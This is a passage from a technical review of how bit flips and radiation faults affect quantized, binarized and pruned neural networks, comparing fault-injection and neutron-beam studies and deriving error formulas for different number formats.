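Lower-precision activations can even help. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) tested BIT, a language network with one-bit weights, at BERs of up to 10%. Accuracy fell by 12% with 8-bit activations, 7% with 4-bit activations and 3.7% with one-bit activations. A wrong weight does more damage when the number it multiplies can be larger. Below a BER of 2%, though, the version with 8-bit activations was the most accurate.

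Lower precision can reduce the number of errors but increase the share that are serious. Breier and colleagues summarise an earlier radiation study of a digit classifier on an FPGA. The binary version gave 39% fewer wrong outputs than the 32-bit version, but 12% more of its errors were misclassifications. If that 12% is a relative increase, the binary version still misclassified about a third fewer digits.

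### Numbers that a whole layer shares

A fault in a layer's zero-point shifts all of the layer's weights in the same direction. In a neuron with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and a scale of S, flipping the top bit of one INT8 weight changes the sum by 128S. Flipping the top bit of the zero-point changes it by 128,000S, because the same error enters all 1,000 products. Errors in separate weights partly cancel, but the errors from a zero-point fault can't cancel when the inputs come from ReLU, which never outputs a negative number.

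Faults in a scaling factor can be just as damaging. After an 8-bit accelerator finishes a sum, it divides the result by this factor to fit it back into 8 bits. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) gives an example in which the factor is 134. Flipping its top bit changes it to 6, which makes the outputs about 22 times too large, and most of them hit the limits of the 8-bit range. A digit classifier with this fault did no better than guessing.

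Gongye and Fei also flipped the top bit of each layer's scaling factor in 8-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Without faults, these networks classified 72.2% and 77.3% of ImageNet images correctly. More than half of the flips in ResNet-18, and 35% of those in ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to chance, which is 0.1% with a thousand classes. Layers near the input were the most sensitive. Flips did less damage in layers with a shortcut around them, because the shortcut carried undamaged data forward. The scaling factors were 8-bit integers, so the vulnerability is not limited to scaling factors stored in floating point.

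Bacellar and colleagues accept that such faults can be catastrophic but argue that they are rare. For a layer with n weights of B_w bits each, a zero-point of B_Z bits and a scale of B_S bits, the shared numbers take up this fraction of the layer's bits:

(B_Z + B_S) / (nB_w + B_Z + B_S)

In the earlier example, with a million INT8 weights and 40 shared bits, about one random flip in 200,000 would hit a shared bit (40 / 8,000,040). Keeping two spare copies of the zero-point and scale would add only 80 bits.

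Shared bits make up a much higher fraction of small layers. A first layer with sixteen 3 × 3 filters and three colour channels has only 432 weights, so the same 40 bits make up 1.1% of it. Their rarity also matters less when there are many faults. In a network with 50 layers and 40 shared bits in each, a BER of 10⁻⁴ gives an 18% chance that at least one shared bit flips, although not every such flip does serious harm.

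Protecting the shared scaling factors adds little overhead only if designers know where they are stored. In the AMD-Xilinx DPU, an FPGA accelerator that Gongye and Fei tested, they are in the program's instructions, so a check on the weights alone would miss them. Clipping unusually large activations may not help either, since a faulty scaling factor can also make a layer's outputs too small.

Some newer formats have many more shared bits. In block floating point, a block of numbers shares one exponent while each number keeps its own mantissa. Zhang, Guan and colleagues note in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AMD's Strix Point processors use this format. If 32 eight-bit numbers shared an 8-bit exponent, the exponent would take up 3% of the block's bits. A flip in the exponent rescales only 32 numbers, but such flips would be thousands of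 times more common than flips in the scale or zero-point of the million-weight layer.

Zhang and colleagues injected faults into the circuits of a block floating-point accelerator and found that exponent faults during computation did much more damage than in ordinary floating point. Their protected design detected at least 98% of errors, ran 3.55% slower on average and used 2.81% more power. This supports the claim that shared numbers can be protected with little overhead, but the protection required a redesigned accelerator.

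### The Chalmers tests of heavily compressed networks

Weight sharing, also called clustering, is another way to compress a network. The software groups similar weights, stores one value for each group in a table called a codebook, and replaces each weight with an index into that table. With eight groups, an index needs three bits. A bit flip in an index changes one weight, while a bit flip in a codebook value changes every weight in its group.

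Ribes, Malek and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology tested three image classifiers with different combinations of pruning, clustering and quantization (*Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, 2021). They flipped one random bit at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 tests. The table gives the loss for the worst-affected layer, in percentage points. The quantized columns cover flips in weights or their indexes.

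| Network | FP32, all versions | Quantized | Quantized and pruned | Quantized, pruned and clustered | Size reduction with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0.07 | 3.95 | 5.12 | 3.13 | 86.3 times |
| LeNet-5 | 0.11 | 3.92 | 17.84 | 12.37 | 83.0 times |
| CaffeNet | 0.53 | 10.39 | 40.50 | 13.56 | 41.6 times |

The study's abstract pairs the highest compression, 86.3 times, with the largest accuracy loss, 13.56 points, but the two figures come from different networks. LeNet-300-100 was compressed the most and lost at most 3.13 points, while the largest loss was in CaffeNet.

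Bit flips in the weight indexes of CaffeNet's second layer caused that loss. Ribes and colleagues assumed that the codebook was in protected memory and injected no faults there, so their results don't measure the danger of a corrupted codebook. With eight groups and 8-bit values, a layer's codebook would take up 64 bits, so protecting it should add little overhead.

The largest loss, 40.50 points, was in a version of CaffeNet without clustering. Clustering may have limited the damage because a wrong index still selects a value the layer already uses, whereas a flip in an ordinary integer can produce any value in the format's range.

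These results conflict with Goldstein's. Both studies flipped single bits in weights, so the number of flips can't explain the disagreement. Ribes and colleagues suggest that FP32 did well because few of its 32 bits are dangerous, and because ReLU and pooling layers (which keep the largest of several values) can remove some extreme results. But they did not investigate the causes.

An average loss of 40 points from one flip in an 8-bit weight is surprisingly large, possibly because the fixed-point range was much wider than the weights needed, the problem that Ruospo and colleagues found in their 32-bit format. If so, the choice of range caused much of the loss, and an 8-bit format with a narrower range might have lost far fewer points.

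### Rare bits that ruin a model

A small average loss can hide a few very dangerous bits. Suppose one bit in 10,000 lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 10% when flipped, and the rest have no effect. The average flip then lowers accuracy by only 0.008 percentage points, but if that one bit flips in a car, the car's network is useless. *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) found that the average loss in a binary image classifier was negligible, but that in the worst case 100 multi-bit faults lowered accuracy by 19.25%.

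Baraza-Calvo, de Andrés and Ruiz García make this argument in a paper for EDCC 2026, a conference on dependable computing, and call quantization "an incomplete solution". According to GSTF's *Paper accepted at EDCC 2026* (2025), they injected single and multiple bit flips into quantized versions of three image classifiers, ShuffleNet V2, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The networks were robust overall, but each flip in a small set of parameters could consistently disrupt their answers. These results support the view that quantized networks tolerate most flips, but count against the conclusion that they need no protection.

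Gongye and Fei looked for dangerous bits throughout a deployed model, including its program code. They compiled a small 8-bit digit classifier into a 5.8 KB file (about 47,000 bits) for the DPU, an accelerator found in some Subaru cars. They flipped each bit in turn and tested the altered model on the real hardware with 10,000 images. They then ran the same network on an ordinary processor, using PyTorch's TorchScript format. They counted a loss as severe if accuracy fell by at least a fifth of its original value, which was 93.12% on the DPU.

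| Result of flipping one bit | DPU | TorchScript |
|---|---|---|
| No change in accuracy | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Minor loss | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Severe loss | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Program failure | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| System lock-up | 8.1% | 0.3% |

About a fifth of the bits in the DPU file, and two-fifths in the TorchScript file, were single points of failure, meaning that one flip caused a severe loss of accuracy, a program failure or a lock-up. Most of these failures would be obvious to the operator, but a severe loss of accuracy is harder to notice because the program keeps running.

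Few of the critical bits were in the stored parameters. Weights and biases took up only about a tenth of the DPU file, and 0.33% of their bits were critical. The worst of these flips, in the biases of the output layer, lowered accuracy to 46.28%. Between 22% and 35% of the bits in the code for the network's layers were critical. A floating-point model also needs code and file headers, and Gongye and Fei did not test one, so most of these failures are weak evidence about the effect of precision. Scaling factors are the main weakness that quantization adds. These figures also come from very small models, and weights probably take up much more of a large model's file.

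Gongye and Fei cite earlier work on floating-point networks in which flipping a weight's top exponent bit severely damaged the model for nearly half the weights. That makes about one weight bit in 64 (1.6%) critical, nearly five times the share in the DPU's weights and biases. The two figures come from different networks and tests, but they suggest that quantization reduces the number of dangerous weight bits without eliminating them.

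If only a few bits are dangerous, engineers can protect those and leave the rest unprotected. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that ranks the bits of quantized weights by their sensitivity. One test case was a chip that compresses data from a particle detector at CERN, where radiation is about 1,000 times as strong as in space. The chip's network has about 2,000 parameters with 6-bit weights, and its designers keep three copies of every weight, an overhead of 200%. Weng and colleagues found that copying only the most sensitive weights could save chip area without reducing accuracy. They also found that a smaller, less accurate network had more sensitive bits than a larger, more accurate one, so compression can reduce the number of bits that are safe to leave unprotected.

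### Wide registers in 8-bit hardware

An 8-bit accelerator still needs wide accumulators to hold its sums. Suppose a 32-bit accumulator holds 5,000, and the hardware divides it by 256 and rounds to get an 8-bit output of 20. Flipping bit 4 adds 16 to the sum, but the output is still 20. Flipping bit 20 adds 1,048,576, which would make the output 4,116, so the hardware clips it to 127, the largest value the signed 8-bit output can hold. In this example, flipping any of the top 17 bits pushes the output to one end of its range.

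*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* measured this risk by flipping single bits in the registers of a simulated 8-bit accelerator. Faults in the 8-bit registers rarely changed an answer. Faults in the 32-bit accumulator changed up to about 25% of answers in a simple three-layer digit classifier, compared with 2.5% and 30% in the two versions of LeNet. The accumulator is wide, and it also holds its running total for many cycles, so a fault has more time to occur before the sum is finished. An earlier study, *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024), found the largest errors in the 32-bit registers, which also contained the most storage cells.

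The weights in such a chip may tolerate bit flips well while its accumulators remain fragile. But floating-point accelerators also have accumulators, and a flipped exponent bit there can do enormous damage. The KU Leuven team did not compare 8-bit and floating-point hardware, so their results show that 8-bit hardware has a weak point, but not that it is the more vulnerable of the two.

Permanent faults in arithmetic circuits can be even more harmful. Porsia and colleagues simulated the 32-bit integer multiplier of a small processor running 8-bit versions of four image classifiers. They injected 1,174 stuck-at faults, one at a time, and tested each on 2,000 images. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by an average of 72.7 percentage points. ResNet18's accuracy, for example, fell from 92.8% to 20.8%. Most faults either did little harm or reduced the network to guessing.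 A single stuck wire can corrupt a large part of the calculation because the processor uses the same multiplier repeatedly. Porsia and colleagues did not test a floating-point multiplier, where a stuck wire could have the same effect.

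## How the way faults are counted changes the answer on precision

Researchers disagree on what to hold equal for a fair comparison of two number formats. Goldstein, like Ribes and colleagues, flipped one bit at a time in every network. Bacellar and colleagues gave every network the same bit error rate (BER), so networks with fewer bits received fewer flips. Other teams put whole chips in a neutron beam and compared them at the same dose. Narrower integers do worse than wider formats at the same number of flips and about equally well at the same BER. At the same dose they can do better, because a chip needs less circuitry to process them.

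### Equal flips and equal error rates

The integer formula from Bacellar and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. In a B-bit integer, the bit in position k is worth 2ᵏ, so flipping it causes a squared error of 4ᵏ. If each bit flips with a small probability p, the expected squared error of the stored integer is:

p(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᴮ⁻¹) = p(4ᴮ − 1)/3

This leaves out terms in p², which are negligible at realistic error rates. Multiplying by the square of the scale S converts the result into real weights. A format that covers −M to M divides a width of 2M into 2ᴮ steps, so S = 2M/2ᴮ and the expected squared error per weight is:

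S² × p(4ᴮ − 1)/3 = (4/3)pM²(1 − 4⁻ᴮ)

The number of bits now appears only in the last factor, which is 0.99998 for INT8 and 0.996 for INT4. The four bits of an INT4 weight are worth M, M/2, M/4 and M/8. An INT8 weight has these same four bits plus four smaller ones. The top bit contributes three-quarters of the squared error, while the four smaller bits add less than half a percent, even though they receive half of the flips.

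The table applies the formula to one million weights with M = 0.5.

| Format | Average flips at a BER of 10⁻⁴ | Total squared error at that BER | Total squared error from exactly 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT16 | 1,600 | 33.3 | 2.1 |
| INT8 | 800 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| INT4 | 400 | 33.2 | 8.3 |
| INT2 | 200 | 31.3 | 15.6 |

By this measure, a researcher who injects 100 flips into each network will find INT4 twice as fragile as INT8, and one who sets a bit error rate (BER) of 10⁻⁴ will find almost no difference. Both results are correct, but equal BER is the better guide to natural memory faults, because a particle is about equally likely to hit any stored bit, and a smaller network has fewer of them. A designer who wants to know how much harm the next fault could do should compare networks at an equal number of flips.

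A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulate such strikes on INT8 networks. In their model, a third of strikes flip more than one bit, and the average strike flips 2.65. Eight neighbouring flips could change every bit of one INT8 weight or of two INT4 weights. An INT4 network would take up less memory and so receive fewer strikes, but a strike that flipped many bits would spread over more of its weights.

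If binary weights are all −0.5 or +0.5, each flip changes a weight by 1, and a BER of 10⁻⁴ gives a total squared error of 100. That is three times the INT8 figure, yet binary networks tolerated much higher error rates than integer ones in the tests by Bacellar and colleagues. One likely reason is that the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the weights, and every binary weight has the full size of 0.5, while most INT8 weights are much smaller than the largest one. If the typical INT8 weight is 0.1, the squared error is 0.33% of the total squared size of the weights, compared with 0.04% for the binary weights.

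### Range matters more than the number of bits

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) reached the same result for INT8 and INT16 in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*. They calculated that one random flip typically changes a number by M/√6 in INT8 and by M/√12 in INT16, which is smaller by a factor of √2. But at equal BER, INT16 has twice as many flips, and the combined size of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the two factors of √2 cancel.

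They checked this by simulating a BER of 10⁻⁶ in two image classifiers, VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, with the same range for INT8 and INT16. They measured relative error, the typical error in a layer's values divided by the typical spread of those values, rather than accuracy. The relative error was about the same in both formats.

The range made a much bigger difference. The relative error rose almost in proportion to it, as the formula predicts. Doubling M quadruples the expected squared error, while going from 8 bits to 4 changes it by less than half a percent. Fault-free accuracy stayed steady over a wide span of ranges, so a designer can often choose a tighter range and gain resilience without losing accuracy. Training can also keep the weights small so that a tighter range fits them.

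This helps to explain some conflicting results. Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy dropped sharply at a BER of 10⁻⁷ in the Ares tests by Reagen and colleagues, but only above 10⁻⁵ in another study. They attribute the difference mainly to the quantization settings. Range alone could produce a gap that large. The squared error depends on pM², so a network with a range ten times too wide reaches the same error at a hundredth of the BER.

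Range may also explain a case in which integers did worse than floating point. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) tested Q2.5, a fixed-point format with two integer bits and five fractional bits. At a BER of 10⁻³, Q2.5 networks failed more often than FP32 or FP16 networks, so the remaining Q2.5 tests used a BER of 10⁻⁴. Q2.5 covers roughly −4 to 4. If a network's weights all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, that range is eight times wider than necessary and makes the expected squared error 64 times larger.

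However, the floating-point networks in that study withstood faults unusually well. Without protection, an FP32 ResNet18 still classified 14.78% of images correctly at a BER of 10⁻³, whereas the FP32 networks that Bacellar and colleagues tested did no better than chance at 10⁻⁵. ResNet18 has over 11 million weights, so a BER of 10⁻³ should flip the top exponent bit in more than 11,000 of them. The ResNet18 study may have injected or filtered faults differently, so its error rates can't safely be compared with those from other studies.

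### From weight error to wrong answers

Squared weight error is not the same as lost accuracy. For a classifier with two classes, Huang and colleagues link the relative error r in the outputs to accuracy with this formula:

accuracy = ½ + ½ erf(1/r)

Here erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Small errors barely affect accuracy, but it falls quickly once they are about as large as the normal spread of the outputs. Accuracy is 99.8% when the error is half that spread, 92% when the two are equal, and 76% when the error is twice the spread. A classifier with more classes loses accuracy at smaller errors, because any of the wrong scores might exceed the right one.

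A version of the formula for many classes closely matched 10,000 repeated tests on a single image. It was less accurate across 10,000 different images, because some images are easier to classify than others, so the team used a fitted curve for that case. The theory also assumes that the sum of many small errors follows a bell curve. That assumption suits a network with hundreds of scattered bit flips better than one with a single flip in a vital place.

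A bit's significance does not always predict how much damage a fault in it will do. Ma and Bloom cite PrioriFI, an earlier study of small quantized networks, which compared pairs of bits and found that the more significant bit was often not the more damaging one. Later steps in a network, such as an activation function, can cancel a large change but pass on a smaller one.

The single-flip experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference between formats comes from the way faults are counted. Suppose that only the top few bits of a weight can change an answer, and that every format has the same number of them. A random flip is then twice as likely to hit one of these bits in an 8-bit weight as in a 16-bit weight. In the first layer of the network that Ruospo and colleagues tested, the rate of unsafe faults should rise by a factor of 1.8 from 18 bits to 10, and by 1.7 from 10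 bits to 6. They found that the rate roughly doubled and then tripled, so the counting explains most of the first rise and part of the second.

The way faults are counted explains very little of Goldstein's result, in which INT8 networks gave wrong answers up to 22.5 times as often as INT16 ones after a single bit flip. The difference in the number of bits can account for a factor of two at most. The rest must have another cause, perhaps different ranges or a smaller gap between the top two scores after coarse rounding.

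Equal BER can also distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. Bacellar and colleagues found that a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy at a BER of 10⁻⁵, while one with 64 hidden neurons was barely affected. They attribute this to errors accumulating over more inputs. But the wide network has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000, so the wide one received 16 times as many flips. In FP32, an average of eight top exponent bits would flip in the wide network and 0.5 in the narrow one. That difference alone might explain the result.

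The way faults are counted also affects findings on depth. Bacellar and colleagues found that deeper networks failed sooner, whereas Huang and colleagues concluded that depth has no direct effect, because an error and the signal around it grow together as they pass through the layers. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues followed errors that began in one layer, while at equal BER every extra layer adds more bit flips.

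### How a format stores negative numbers

Two formats can have the same number of bits and the same range but respond differently to the same bit flip. Most integer hardware uses two's complement, in which the top bit of an INT8 number is worth −128. In sign-magnitude encoding, the top bit gives only the sign, and the other seven bits give the size.

In the earlier comparison of formats, flipping the top bit turned an INT8 weight of 0.05 into −0.45. In sign-magnitude encoding, the same flip gives only −0.05. Flipping any other bit changes the weight by the same amount in both encodings.

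Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, compared two's complement with sign-magnitude in six networks that classified images or recognised spoken digits. For each network, they looked for the highest bit error rate at which the classification error rose by less than 0.5% of its starting value. Sign-magnitude raised this limit by up to ten times. They also simulated two's complement with a sign bit that never failed. Sign-magnitude did as well as this perfect protection in three of the networks and came within 20% of it in the other three.

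The gain from sign-magnitude depends on weights being small compared with the range. In one of the networks, flipping the sign bit did over ten times more damage in two's complement than in sign-magnitude for more than 99.9% of the weights. For a weight of size w, sign-magnitude reduces the top bit's share of the expected squared error from pM² to 4pw². If all one million weights in the earlier calculation were 0.05, the total squared error at a BER of 10⁻⁴ would fall from 33 to about 9. The predicted gain is therefore about four times, less than half the largest gain Pyne and colleagues measured. Flips in the top bit may harm accuracy more than their squared size suggests.

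Sign-magnitude uses no extra memory, but it requires changing the hardware. Its advantage is as large as many of the published differences between precisions, so a study that changes both the encoding and the number of bits can't show which change caused its result.

Random variation in training can produce a difference nearly as big. Pyne and colleagues trained 20 copies of one image classifier with identical settings but different random starting points. In two's complement, the BER a copy could tolerate varied by up to 4.5 times, even though the team measured each copy against its own fault-free accuracy. If a study trains one INT8 network and one INT4 network and finds a threefold difference, that difference may be due to chance in training rather than precision.

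### Counting errors on a whole chip

A particle can also hit arithmetic units, control circuits or, on an FPGA, the configuration that defines the circuit. Beam tests measure a chip's overall sensitivity as a cross section, the number of errors divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, estimated it like this:

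cross section = (chance that a flip reaches the output) × (bits the design uses) × (cross section of one bit)

Per-fault sensitivity is the chance that a bit flip reaches the output, and the number of bits determines the exposure. Quantization can raise per-fault sensitivity while lowering exposure.

The team compared two versions of a small digit classifier on an FPGA. One used 32-bit floating point throughout, and the other had binary weights in its convolutional layers, which pick out visual features. They injected about 11 million faults into the configuration and combined the results with the manufacturer's figure for the sensitivity of each bit. The partly binary version had a 39% lower cross section. That figure is an estimate from injected faults, not a beam measurement, although Breier and colleagues summarise the work as a radiation study.

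The 12% increase in serious errors is in percentage points. Of the errors that reached the output, 26% changed the answer in the floating-point version and 38% did in the partly binary one. For every 100 output errors in the floating-point version, the partly binary version would have 61, so the number of wrong digits would fall from 26 to 23, or by about 11%. If the 12% were a relative increase, the reduction would be about a third.

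Even that small advantage disappears once ordinary mistakes count. The floating-point version was about 93% accurate without faults, and the partly binary one about 88%. If a is the accuracy, c the cross section, f the number of particles arriving per second on each square centimetre and e the time per image, the average number of images before a failure is:

a / (1 − a + cfe)

At sea level, cfe was around 10⁻²⁰ for these networks, so radiation made no visible difference. The floating-point version processed 13 or 14 images before a failure, and the partly binary one processed seven or eight. The formula doesn't account for the persistence of configuration faults. At 233 nanoseconds per image, one such fault could spoil about four million answers a second until someone reloads the configuration. But even if radiation's effect were millions of times larger, it would be negligible beside an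 error rate of 7%. Radiation could matter more in a much harsher environment or with a much more accurate network.

### A beam test at equal accuracy

Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, avoided the accuracy problem by building FP32, FP16 and INT8 versions of a digit classifier that were all 95% accurate. They exposed all three to a neutron beam at Los Alamos. In the table, the total number of FP32 output errors is set to 100, and the last column is the product of the other two.

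| Format | Output errors at equal dose | Share that changed the answer | Wrong answers at equal dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| FP16 | 78 | about 18% | 14 |
| INT8 | 28 | about 15% | 4 |

FP16 produced fewer errors than FP32 but about twice as many wrong digits. Libano and colleagues attribute the extra wrong digits to the sign and exponent, which take up a larger share of the bits in FP16 (6 of 16) than in FP32 (9 of 32). INT8 was the best format by either count, although an INT8 error was about twice as likely as an FP32 error to change the answer.

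The definition of an error also affects the size of INT8's advantage. Many FP32 errors were tiny, because most of the bits in an FP32 number belong to the mantissa. When the team ignored output changes of up to 1%, the number of harmless errors fell by 43% in FP32 and not at all in INT8. FP32 then had about twice as many errors as INT8, instead of 3.6 times as many.

Most of the gain probably came from exposing less circuitry to radiation. The INT8 design used 64% fewer of the FPGA's resources and had 72% fewer errors. In a second experiment, the team compared two INT8 designs that differed only in how many calculations they performed at once. The larger one used 130 times the resources and had 133 times the cross section. The benefit could be smaller on a chip with fixed circuits, which an engineer can't shrink when moving a network from FP32 to INT8. In an earlier GPU test that Libano and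 colleagues cite, though, lower-precision floating point did reduce radiation sensitivity.

The chip mattered more than the number format. The same INT8 circuit was about ten times as sensitive on an older 28-nanometre FPGA as on a newer 16-nanometre one.

### Errors per hour and errors per image

A cross section gives the number of errors in a period of exposure, but a faster chip does more work in that period. INT8 was faster than FP32 as well as smaller, so its advantage was 3.6 times when errors were counted per hour and over six times when they were counted per image.

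Which of the two INT8 designs is more reliable depends on whether errors are counted per hour or per image. The larger design had 133 times as many errors per hour, but it was over 1,000 times faster, so it completed more than seven times as many images for each error. Libano and colleagues conclude that accelerators should be as parallel as possible.

That advice suits a satellite that processes a fixed batch of images and then switches the chip off. A car's chip has to stay on between camera frames, and its configuration remains exposed during that time. If both designs can keep up with the camera, the larger one gains nothing from its speed and fails 133 times as often. Car safety limits are in failures per hour, so the smaller design is far better for a car.

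### Recent beam tests

Three beam tests from 2026 add evidence about real devices, but none compares number formats. Memon and colleagues tested only a 16-bit fixed-point network in their proton beam. The 2021 experiment is still the most direct comparison of precisions under radiation, but it used one very small network.

In *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) exposed a commercial AI chip to neutrons and recorded 14,018 soft errors. Of these, 99.97% were changes in recognition accuracy or processing time, and some of the changes were improvements. This total can't be compared with a count of misclassified digits because it includes answers that arrived slightly early.

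Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, tested a spiking network, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. In the neutron beam, a bit flipped in the chip's 262,144-bit weight memory about every 46 seconds. But the digit-recognition task used only 10,240 of those bits, or 3.9%, so a flip that could affect the task occurred only about every 20 minutes. Shrinking a network on a chip with a fixed amount of memory has a similar effect, because just as many bits flip but fewer of them are bits the network uses.

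In two of Nijsink and colleagues' six beam runs, each about four hours long, accuracy dropped abruptly. When they simulated weight flips at the rate they had measured in the beam, accuracy mostly declined gradually. They suspect that faults elsewhere in the circuit caused the sudden drops. A comparison based only on the BER of the weight memory would miss such faults in any number format.

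## Whether pruning makes networks more or less vulnerable

Pruning has two opposing effects on a network's vulnerability to faults. Engineers can prune a network because many of its weights contribute little to its answers. Some researchers regard these spare weights as protection, because a fault in one of them may do no harm. In their view, pruning leaves fewer weights to share the work, so each fault matters more. Others point out that a smaller network stores fewer bits and does fewer calculations, so fewer faults occur in it.

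### Redundancy against exposure

If e is the number of faults a network meets during a task and s is the chance that one fault changes its answer, pruning multiplies the failure rate by:

(e after / e before) × (s after / s before)

Suppose faults strike the arithmetic circuits, and a pruned network needs one fifth of the original operations. It is then exposed to one fifth as many faults, so it fails more often than the original only if each fault is more than five times as likely to change the answer. If each fault is only twice as likely to do so, the failure rate falls by 60%.

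An experiment that injects one fault into each network measures only s, and can make pruning look worse than it is. For example, if a layer has 1,000 weights and a flip does harm only when it hits one of 100 important ones, pruning the other 900 makes a random flip ten times as likely to do harm. But at the same bit error rate (BER), the pruned layer gets a tenth as many flips, so the important weights are hit as often as before and the failure rate doesn't change.

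Pruning lowers the failure rate if some of the removed weights could have caused failures. They often could, because the damage from a bit flip depends on the weight's new value as well as its old one. For example, in an INT8 format with weights from −0.5 to 0.5, a weight of 0 contributes nothing, but flipping its top bit changes it to −0.5. However, pruning may also make the remaining weights more important, because the network's output now depends only on them.

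Pruning also reduces exposure only if it shrinks whatever the faults are hitting.

| Where faults strike | Exposure depends on | Unstructured pruning | Structured pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | bits stored | helps if the memory leaves out the zeros | helps |
| Arithmetic registers | operations performed | helps if the chip skips the zeros | helps |
| FPGA configuration | size of the circuit | helps only with a smaller circuit | helps only with a smaller circuit |

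### Per-fault sensitivity after pruning

Most single-fault experiments support the redundancy argument. In *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks*, Guillemé, Kritikakou and colleagues (2025) injected faults into a statistical sample of locations in fixed-point image networks. They pruned individual connections and found that the networks became more sensitive to faults as more connections were removed. Because they tested one fault per inference, the result does not measure how many faults a smaller network would encounter.

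In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) built three versions of the road-scene network from their earlier work, with ReLU, sigmoid and hard sigmoid activations. A hard sigmoid replaces the sigmoid's curve with straight lines, so it takes less computation. They removed whole filters in two rounds, retrained after each, and allowed the overlap between predicted and true regions to fall by at most 1.5 points. They then flipped single bits in the FP32 parameters and measured the average share of pixels whose label changed.

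| Activation | Error rate before pruning | Error rate after pruning | Parameters left | Operations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.21% | 6.16% | 1.0% | 24% |
| Sigmoid | 2.55% | 2.87% | 4.4% | 48% |
| Hard sigmoid | 2.30% | 3.36% | 4.7% | 30% |

The error rate rose by about 46% in the ReLU and hard sigmoid networks, and by 13% in the sigmoid network. The sigmoid network lost slightly more of its parameters than the hard sigmoid one but kept far more of its operations. Pruning removed filters mostly from its middle layers, which hold most of the parameters and are the least sensitive to faults. The choice of filters to remove may therefore matter more than the number of parameters removed.

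If faults strike only the weight memory, pruning cut the ReLU network's exposure by a factor of 97 and raised its measured sensitivity by 46%, which would leave about 1.5% of the original errors at equal BER. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the team injected about the same number of faults into each group of parameters, whatever its size, so the average counts small, sensitive groups and large, robust ones equally. A random flip would usually land in the robust middle layers before pruning, but would land in a sensitive layer much more often afterwards, so the sensitivity to a truly random flip may have risen by far more than 46%.

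Some of the increase comes from the FP32 format. A parameter between 1 and 2 has an exponent field of 127, or 01111111 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111111, which FP32 reserves for infinity and invalid results. As Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe explain in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), pruning removes channels whose parameters are mostly near zero, so a higher proportion of the remaining parameters are between 1 and 2. In the ReLU network, that proportion rose from 8.12% to 12.69%, averaged over the parameter groups, and the average error from flipping the top exponent bit rose from 35.45% to 50.95%.

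An integer network has no such codes. When the team also converted the pruned ReLU network to 8-bit weights, the average error rate fell to 0.76%, and only the 32-bit biases were still sensitive. This shows that integers helped the pruned network, but the 2025 study did not test an unpruned 8-bit version, so it doesn't show how pruning affects an integer network.

The Chalmers tests by Ribes and colleagues do make that comparison. Pruning left CaffeNet, a small network that classifies colour photographs, with 11.7% of its weights. The table shows the average accuracy lost after one flip in an 8-bit weight, in percentage points. The last column is the increase in that loss multiplied by 0.117, which estimates how pruning would change the total loss at the same bit error rate.

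| Layer | Loss, unpruned | Loss, pruned | Increase | Relative loss at equal BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 0.36 | 4.66 | 12.9 times | 1.5 |
| Second convolutional | 7.31 | 14.91 | 2.0 times | 0.24 |
| Third convolutional | 7.31 | 13.15 | 1.8 times | 0.21 |
| Final | 10.39 | 40.50 | 3.9 times | 0.46 |

Pruning made every layer more sensitive to a single flip, but in three of the four layers the increase was well below the break-even factor of 8.5. The results therefore look very bad for pruning when each network receives one flip, but mostly favourable at equal BER. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every layer kept the same share of its weights and that the losses from separate flips add up, and it leaves out the memory needed to record where the remaining weights belong.

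### Fewer weights, fewer flips

Gao, Yao and colleagues tested this argument on real hardware (*Reliability evaluation of FPGA based pruned neural networks*, 2022). They used VGG16, a 16-layer classifier with about 15.2 million weights, to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. They pruned it in two ways. Magnitude-based pruning, an unstructured method, zeroed the smallest weights anywhere in the network. Filter pruning, a structured method, removed whole filters with the smallest total weight from layers that could lose them without much harm.

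Both methods barely reduced accuracy at moderate pruning rates. With 8-bit weights, the original network was 92.67% accurate, and removing 70% of its weights lowered that to 92.56%. At 80%, magnitude-based pruning reduced accuracy to 85.58%, while filter pruning kept it at 92.61%. The reliability tests therefore covered magnitude-based pruning up to 70% and filter pruning up to 80%.

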